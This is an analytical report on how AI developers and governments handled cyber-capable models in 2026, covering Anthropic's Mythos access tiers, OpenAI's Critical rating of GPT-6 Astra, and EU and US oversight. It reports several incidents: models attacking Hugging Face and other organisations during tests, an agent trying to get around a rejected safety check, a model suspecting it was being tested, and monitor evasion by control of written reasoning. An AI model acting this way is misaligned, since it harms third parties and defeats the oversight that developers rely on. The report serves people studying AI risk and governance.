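To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. It also promised designated government bodies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and agreed to tell them about serious bypasses. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the new classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to improve security.

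### From a partner list to three tiers

Over the summer, Anthropic looked for ways to let more defenders benefit from the model without giving them the model itself. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) that most of the risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. Someone who can only press a "scan" button and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes cannot ask for an exploit.

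Large business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. Anthropic also began helping security companies build the model into their own products. The output of these products is not completely safe, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, but it leaves out the exploit, which had worried Anthropic most in April.

Anthropic kept the split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos in the next versions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

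A larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest of the programme's three tiers. Anthropic's current rules set these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks |
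| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In April, Anthropic restricted access to the whole model. Now every tier includes the newest Mythos model, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program can apply for Defense Access with a passport and a photo taken on a phone. In the spring, they would have needed to belong to one of about 50 chosen organisations or get access through a separate scheme for open-source maintainers.

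Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems by default. A firm that tests other companies' security needs a second approval for each service it sells. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. From 15 December 2026, it will also require Defense Access users to log in with methods that a fake website can't intercept, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. Otherwise, a criminal who stole such a key could use the relaxed safeguards without being vetted.

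Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, describes the same arrangement as before, with one underlying model and two sets of safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the new Fable blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on which requests the classifiers now allow, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

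A model's name has become a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. An Opus model was the weak substitute in June, but by the autumn a newer one needed strong safeguards. A promise that Fable is no more dangerous than the latest Opus would now reassure people much less.

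### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and Anthropic's own documents partly support his view. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including in the Linux kernel. They advised defenders without access to Mythos to start with the public models.

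Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview found more flaws, and more severe ones, but its main answer to the argument that the restriction was unnecessary is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Opus 4.6 almost never turned its findings into working exploits, and Mythos Preview often did. This is a good reply, but it also means that the thousands of unknown flaws Anthropic led its announcement with were not its best evidence. A smaller number of complete attacks on well-defended software would have made the case better.

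In June, Anthropic made the same argument as the critics when it defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. The two positions are consistent if models are always judged by what they add to the tools people already have. By that standard, neither withholding Mythos Preview for finding a flaw that Opus 4.6 could also find nor withdrawing Fable 5 for finding one that Haiku 4.5 could exploit would be justified.

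### What outsiders could check

More than 99% of the flaws had no fix when Anthropic announced its decision, so the company withheld their details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify".

Anthropic offered a partial remedy by publishing a *hash* for each of several documents on the secret flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document that doesn't reveal the document's contents. Changing even one letter of the document would produce a different code. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the software's maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting it. Anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April.

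A few hashes can't show that the flaws are serious, though, or that there are thousands of them. For that, Anthropic relied on a sample of 198 reports, in which its outside reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. In a larger check that Anthropic published in May, reviewers confirmed only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings.

The early sample therefore made the model's ratings look more reliable than they were. The main claim still holds, because if 62% of all 6,202 such ratings in that search were right, the model found more than 3,800 serious flaws. Outside groups also confirmed parts of Anthropic's account. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that the model had found in Firefox, ExploitBench's developers checked its results on their benchmark, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it independently. Most of this evidence arrived after the decision,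 so critics were right that outsiders could not properly judge the decision in April.

The secrecy also made it harder to rule out a commercial motive. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, asks whether the restriction was extreme caution or ingenious marketing. It could have been both. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales and offered up to $100 million in free use, but it also got worldwide attention for a model that few people could try. Outsiders can test Anthropic's claims about the model more easily than its motives, and those claims have mostly held up.

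### Who chose the defenders

Axios observes that success in cybersecurity used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to the best models. That gives AI companies power over who succeeds. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while a smaller competitor had to protect its customers with weaker tools. Several launch partners also had business ties to Anthropic, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to its models.

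Anthropic can reply that its partners' work protects many people besides the partners. When the Linux Foundation helps fix a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the fix benefits, including the partners' competitors. This is a strong argument for giving early access to maintainers of widely used software. It is weaker for a bank that uses the model on its private systems, because a flaw that JPMorganChase removes from its own code may remain in another bank's.

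The October rules address part of the complaint. Any organisation can now read the conditions and apply, and one that fails can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still writes the conditions and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be best placed to do such work. Under the October rules, Anthropic still runs the programme, and the US government helps review applications only for the highest tier. This may reassure an American power company, but a foreign one that wants to test its own grid now needs approval from Anthropic, in consultation with the US government.

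## OpenAI's Critical rating and release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models without a written cyber threshold. OpenAI had published one in April 2025, so when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its top level, in September 2026, outsiders could compare the rating with the threshold. OpenAI issued the rating less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra and released the model two days later.

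### Two warnings before Astra

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. From then on, it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High, the lower of its two cyber levels. This gave the company time to build safeguards before a test result required them.

OpenAI also explained that a model would rate High if it could develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This explanation later made Astra's rating harder to judge, because it comes close to part of the definition of Critical, the higher level. A model that can break into one well-defended system may rate only High, because that part of the Critical definition requires the ability to break into many without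 human help.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first High model eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The company was also starting a trial of trusted access for defenders. OpenAI has since called this the first model it "treated as" High, which leaves open whether the tests had established that the model was High.

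| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Began planning as though each new model could reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | Announced its first model at High |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| 10 August | Introduced its two Daybreak access tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
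| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 22 September | Added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treats as High |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical |
| 17 November | Published the system card for GPT-6.2 |

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of surprising test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day. OpenAI decided to add protections before it knew whether Astra was Critical.

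The case for such a rule depends on how much each mistake would cost. As an invented example, suppose stricter controls cost OpenAI $100 million in delays and remove the danger completely. Suppose also that without them, a Critical model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion.

| Chance that the model is Critical | Expected loss without the controls | Cost of the controls |
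|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 30% | $600 million | $100 million |

With these figures, the controls are worth imposing once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5%, so a company that waited until that chance exceeded 50% would act too late.

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" does not include a figure like that 5%. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any strong model, because failed tests never prove that a model lacks an ability. In practice, it must mean that the doubt has become too large to ignore. OpenAI based its judgement on Astra's strong preliminary results and on expert assessments, but did not state how much doubt it would have accepted.

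The "cannot rule out" rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. Usually, a company that tests less thoroughly finds less danger and can release its model sooner. Under this rule, poor testing leaves the doubt unresolved, so the controls stay. But this only works if someone raises the doubt, and at OpenAI the company itself is responsible for doing so.

The controls also become more burdensome the longer they last. The rule is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure while testers look for better evidence. OpenAI used it this way and issued a definite rating 26 days later.

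### What stopped inside the company

OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in in July when it made the August statement. The paused work included *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Work that stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
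| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | OpenAI was raising the safety and security standards for its training systems | One large run restarted on 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | When the work met the controls |

Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold on 1 September.

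The "cannot rule out" statement therefore didn't stop Astra's development altogether. Teams whose work already met the new controls could carry on, while others had to adopt the controls first. OpenAI also began requiring new versions of Astra to pass tests of their behaviour before employees could use them. Even then, only some employees could use Astra as a coding assistant at first.

OpenAI restarted the large training run for a future version of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The future version could turn out to be more dangerous than the model OpenAI was about to rate. OpenAI's rules allow such a restart if the safeguards are adequate, and the company reported that the new requirements were in place. But outsiders learned of the restart only afterwards and had to rely on OpenAI's word that the requirements had been met.

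### Trials on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on trials that its own experts supervised. The trials are stronger evidence than Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, which contamination may have raised. In the trials, the model had to find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks.

Astra received a goal, the target's source code and finished version, and common research tools such as debuggers. It could search the web, run at its highest effort setting and direct up to 64 copies of itself. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but could not guide the research.

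Astra took 29 hours to develop the browser attack and another 12 to adapt it to the official version of the browser, which had defences the first copy lacked. The attack combined several previously unknown flaws. When someone opened a harmful web page file, it escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

In the operating system trial, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the model had combined several flaws, but in the system card two days later it wrote that Astra had found several flaws and used one of them to complete the attack. The outcome is the same, but the first version would be stronger evidence of skill, since combining flaws is usually harder than using one.

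If both attacks worked on the same computer, an attacker could use the browser attack to get in when the victim opened a file, then use the operating system attack to take full control. Outsiders can't tell whether the attacks would work together, because OpenAI reported the trials separately and, to protect people whose software may still lack the fixes, has not named the products.

OpenAI refers to "several" such trials but describes only these two and gives no success rate. A success rate would help outsiders estimate how many other systems Astra can break into.

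### What Irregular found

OpenAI also had the security firm Irregular test Astra. In Irregular's set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw allowed a person without an account to read and change any data in a widely used database system. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, and Sol completed six.

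However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to contradict OpenAI's trials, but the two sets of tests had different conditions and answered different questions:

| | OpenAI's expert-led trials | Irregular's tests on real software and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Hardened software, including a browser and an operating system | 226 challenges of varying difficulty |
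| Internet access | Could search the web | No public internet access |
| Main result | Broke into both targets | Solved 86, none on a fully hardened target |
| Best evidence of | How far Astra can get with one difficult target | How many kinds of product Astra can attack |

Web access may explain part of the difference, because Astra could look up technical documents and earlier research. A result similar to Irregular's appeared in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Astra can defeat some well-defended software, but the results do not show that it can do so routinely.

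### Does the evidence fit the definition?

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's public explanation of GPT-6 Astra's rating closely follows the first, which concerns unknown flaws in "many hardened" critical systems.

The best-supported part of the first condition is that Astra can write working exploits for unknown flaws. It did so in both trials, and other people confirmed the results. It also worked almost entirely alone. The experts stepped in when they noticed the browser's missing defences, but gave Astra a harder target and no hint about how to attack it.

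The definition also requires exploits "of all severity levels". Astra's successes ranged from access to a database's contents to full control of a computer, which covers the most serious end well. However, the operating system attack only works if the attacker already has an account on the machine.

The evidence for "many hardened" systems is much weaker. OpenAI described only two successes against hardened software. Irregular found flaws in a wider range of products, but none of its successes were against fully hardened targets. The first condition therefore looks satisfied only if the reader combines the range of products in Irregular's tests with the hardened targets in OpenAI's. The condition may well be met, since a model that can break into a modern browser and an operating system can probably break into other hardened software too, but the tests did not show this directly.

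OpenAI also had to decide what counts as a critical system. None of the successes it described involved power stations, factory equipment or banks, although its list of catastrophes to prevent includes attacks on all three. But the organisations that run them all use browsers and operating systems, so the tests were relevant to them.

In September, Astra's CyScenarioBench results were the main evidence for the second condition, that the model can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The results show that Astra can pursue a long attack, but not that its strategies were new or that the targets were hardened. The evidence improved in December, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, though nobody was defending that network.

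OpenAI's decision about another model makes the rating harder to understand. On 10 August, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, not Critical, and described what its researchers had already found with it:

- two unknown flaws in Chrome's script engine, which together could break out of the engine's walled-off memory
- at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a way for an untrusted app to gain higher privileges
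- three critical flaws in a popular database, one of which could let an attacker run code from a distance
- more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges

This list covers more products than the two trials that OpenAI described for Astra. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in some tasks, but not by enough to be Critical. One likely difference is that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber as a tool, whereas its experts deliberately let Astra work without help. If this explains the different ratings, they depended on the phrase "without human intervention" in the definition of Critical, and a skilled criminal might get Critical-level results from a model rated High by guiding it.

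Critical is a reasonable rating for Astra, though not an obvious one. An overcautious rating would also have done little harm by 1 September, because OpenAI had already put most of the required controls in place.

### Why the highest rating did not prevent release

OpenAI's rules allow the release of a model rated Critical if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders decided that Astra's did. OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report behind that decision, leaving out details an attacker could use.

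The leaders had to consider two dangers. The first was that a criminal might use Astra for an attack. OpenAI's main argument on this point was that Astra refused far more harmful requests than its predecessor, Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyber attacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI also relied on classifiers to block harmful requests that Astra did not refuse, and on stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

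The other danger was that Astra might attack something without permission. OpenAI argued that Astra was much less likely to do this than Sol. In one test, the model could come across a message board that other AI agents appeared to use. In runs where the model found the board, Sol took a specific unauthorised action 52% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, a safety check rejected the model's action. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 7.3% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never tried to.

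For Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitors like the ones it uses internally. They read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can pause a task. OpenAI also tested its older safeguards against the events of July and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had been on. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary customers' use of the model, which has such safeguards, but less so about OpenAI's own tests, because the company had switched the safeguards off for a test when the break-in happened.

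The argument is weakest on these monitors. OpenAI admitted on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, testers told models to follow odd rules in their written reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its written reasoning this well could also leave out evidence of a harmful plan.

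OpenAI replied that Astra evaded monitors in tests where people told it to, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. This is a fair point, but it relies on Astra's good behaviour, and the monitors are there in case that behaviour fails. They would be least reliable if Astra were deliberately hiding what it was doing. Astra's good test results are also harder to interpret because, in a simulation of internal coding work, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol.

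### Who could use which abilities

An OECD database entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), written by AI and not an official OECD view, reported that only selected organisations had access at first. By 8 September, the model was reaching ordinary ChatGPT users, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). They received a model with most of its attack abilities blocked:

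| User | Access to cyber abilities at or soon after launch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security; exploit writing blocked |
| User whose account OpenAI considers high-risk | Fewer tasks, because Astra also refuses many that could serve either attack or defence |
| Small group of selected testers | Advanced security work |
| Approved Daybreak Blue user | Finding, confirming and fixing flaws, with access expanding in stages |

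Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also described exploit writing as blocked for now. But with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed most requests to demonstrate an exploit.

OpenAI's approach resembled Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more than Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Both companies gave the public a strong general model and gave vetted defenders more of its cyber abilities. Anthropic gave the two versions different names, while OpenAI mostly used one name and varied what each account could do.

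OpenAI warned that its monitors might also interrupt harmless work unrelated to security, especially when an agent ran for a long time. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, might be able to check the interrupted action and continue, but this option was not available in software connected directly to the model. For example, a bakery using such software to sort invoices overnight might find in the morning that the job had stopped.

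Customers could avoid some of this by choosing a less capable model, which would probably be enough for the bakery's invoices. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it treated them as High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models.

### "Releases it anyway"

On 4 September, the technology site TechRadar criticised the release in a headline. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, wrote that the company "releases it anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". The cost of developing a model would be a poor reason to release it, since an expensive model can be just as dangerous as a cheap one. OpenAI's formal justification instead argued that the danger came from Astra's full abilities, which the public would not have access to.

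A model with strong safeguards can pose less risk to the public than a weaker model with poor ones, so releasing GPT-6 Astra did not necessarily mean that OpenAI had ignored its own warning. But this defence depends on OpenAI's own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

The timing gave sceptics little chance to examine the evidence. OpenAI had warned the public about Astra four weeks earlier, which is more notice than its rules clearly required. But it published the rating only two days before the release and the full system card on the day itself, so anyone who found a serious mistake in the card would have done so after people had started using the model.

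Later events can support either view of the company. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that a model called GPT-6.1 would probably face delays. Holding back a model is evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up a release when it had concerns, but it also suggests that the summer's problems were not over.

### GPT-6 Cyber and later access

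In September, OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced attack abilities from nearly everyone outside the company. Two months later, it offered selected customers a model rated Critical and built for such work. The 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find flaws and confirm that an attacker could exploit them, while staying within limits the researcher sets.

OpenAI tested those limits with hard exploit tasks and tempting forbidden targets, as it had done with Astra. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked the forbidden targets in 0.07% of runs, while GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51%. OpenAI saw no such attacks when it added the safety instructions that customers' versions include. A security firm could still see some if it gave the model thousands of tasks unlike those in the test.

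Astra has also helped defenders. In an early search of Firefox, it found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two about equal, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, customers may gain less from the specialised model's extra skill than from permission to use it.

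Riley describes access as of early November:

| Access level | Models | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Astra, for defensive work | A growing number of organisations and individual researchers |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Every customer in the tier |
| Daybreak Red, first group | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers, with the rest of the tier to follow within weeks |

OpenAI was also creating a separate Daybreak Red group for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. By default, customers who connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must do so from a network OpenAI has approved, so a thief who stole a customer's access key would also need to get into that network. Individuals in the Daybreak programme must use physical security keys, and all users must make legal commitments about how they will use the models.

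OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's release. The card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and includes tests for the Critical cyber level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, complained about how often they appear, opening *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) with "We have to stop meeting like this." This pace leaves outside reviewers only a few weeks to examine one Critical model before the next arrives.

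## What governments require and have asked for

Neither the United States nor the EU makes a company get permission before it releases a model like GPT-6 Astra. Governments influence these decisions in other ways, only some of which have legal force:

| Measure | Legal force | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes, the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
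| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Only if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable |
| US export control order of June 2026 | Binding on Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| US request about GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Only because OpenAI agreed |
| US testing under the June 2026 executive order | Voluntary for developers | No |
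| Tests by the UK and US government institutes | By agreement with the developer | No |

### Cyber attacks under EU law

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that provide the most advanced models in the EU have four main duties under the AI Act: testing the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. A *systemic risk* is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage across the EU.

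The details are in a Code of Practice from the European Commission (2025). Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed. Doing so reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of "cyber offence", which means helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model would probably not qualify if it helped one gang steal from a dental practice, but it might if it let hundreds of gangs do so.

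For cyber risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A policy without a cyber threshold is therefore not enough by itself, and Anthropic's main safety policy appears to have none. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Astra has reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cyber levels, so a signatory that used only those levels would now have to add a third.

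The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before going ahead, for example by limiting who can use the model. The Code gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so two companies with the same test results could decide differently.

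### The test evidence a company must provide

Each signatory sends a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain every test result that helps to explain the risk, with enough detail to reveal many of the errors that make scores misleading:

| What the company must provide | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|
| How testers tried to get the model's best performance | Whether a small budget or poor tools made the score too low |
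| How they ran and scored each test | Whether a faulty grader distorted the result |
| At least five random samples of the model's work on each test | Whether the model did the task or found a shortcut |
| A comparison of the risk with safeguards and at the model's full ability | How much the company is relying on its safeguards |
| Why the company accepts the risk, and when that reasoning would no longer hold | When the company should reconsider its decision |

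Five samples may be too few to reveal cheating. If a model cheats in one run out of ten, five random runs have only a 41% chance of including one where it cheated. The AI Office would need 22 runs for a 90% chance. It can ask for more runs but may not realize that it needs them.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the day the model goes on the market. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter report first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. People could then use the model for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and after a serious incident or near miss that undermines a report's reasoning.

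After release, signatories must generally give independent testers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements go further than OpenAI's rules, which provide for independent testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it.

Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, so the five-day limit would have fallen on 25 July. The Code applies this duty throughout a model's life, including development, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act itself covers research.

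### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can ask for information, get access to a model to run its own tests, require a company to reduce a risk, and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses such a request can be fined under the Act.

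The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and plans to use its formal powers only if these are not enough. This is a sensible way to handle a company that has misunderstood a rule, but it is slow if a dangerous model is already on sale.

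The AI Office may also have too few staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists who can help the office, as well as a secure channel through which AI companies' employees can report violations.

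### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns attacks that AI models carried out while being evaluated. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU.

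*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Neither company was therefore under formal investigation, although Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected investigations to open in December or January. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU as investigating both companies.

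The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the Commission may be unable to act. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such a failure.

Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers during a company's test in May, and the company releases the model in September. If the exemption covers the test, the Commission might still ask whether the company considered the break-in before the release, but it could not penalise the company for running the test carelessly. The EU would then have more power over a model with its safeguards on than over the tests in which the worst known incidents happened.

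### The US request about GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. When OpenAI announced the model, it said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. The restriction also covered two weaker models, Terra and Luna.

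The reported reason was security. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's specialised models had alarmed officials, who wanted to keep such abilities from criminals and hostile states. Neither their article nor the Axios one quotes an official naming a test result or a threshold that Sol had crossed.

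OpenAI's own results were less alarming. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but not a working one, and OpenAI rated the model below Critical. It argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. The government could reasonably have wanted to check this assessment, since OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model.

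OpenAI had expected a gradual release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. It cooperated but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept good tools from defenders. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, though it had good reason to think that an order might follow if it refused. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to stop Anthropic's newest models, the first known use of this kind according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

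The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" after more tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official was right about the law, but OpenAI still waited for the tests and meetings before opening the model to everyone.

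Sol became available to the public on 9 July. Two days later, Sol and other models began breaking into Hugging Face. The attack supports the government's view that Sol was dangerous, but not the limit on customers that the government asked for. That limit would not have prevented the attack, which came from OpenAI's own tests with the usual safeguards off.

### The June executive order and a secret rulebook

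The government made its request before it had a regular process for testing new models. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had given several agencies 60 days to create one. Under the order, the agencies develop classified tests of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

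Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

Keeping the tests secret reduces the risk of contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend, because the government could publish the level of ability that concerns it without revealing the test questions.

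On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework with AI companies at the White House. The government did not plan to publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents that day. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and record who uses it.

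The limit on employees is important because some models have attacked other systems before being released. However, the officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. By then, a model could have spent months in training and internal tests without this protection.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its model, but the US government could still have tested such models after release to learn what attackers could do with them.

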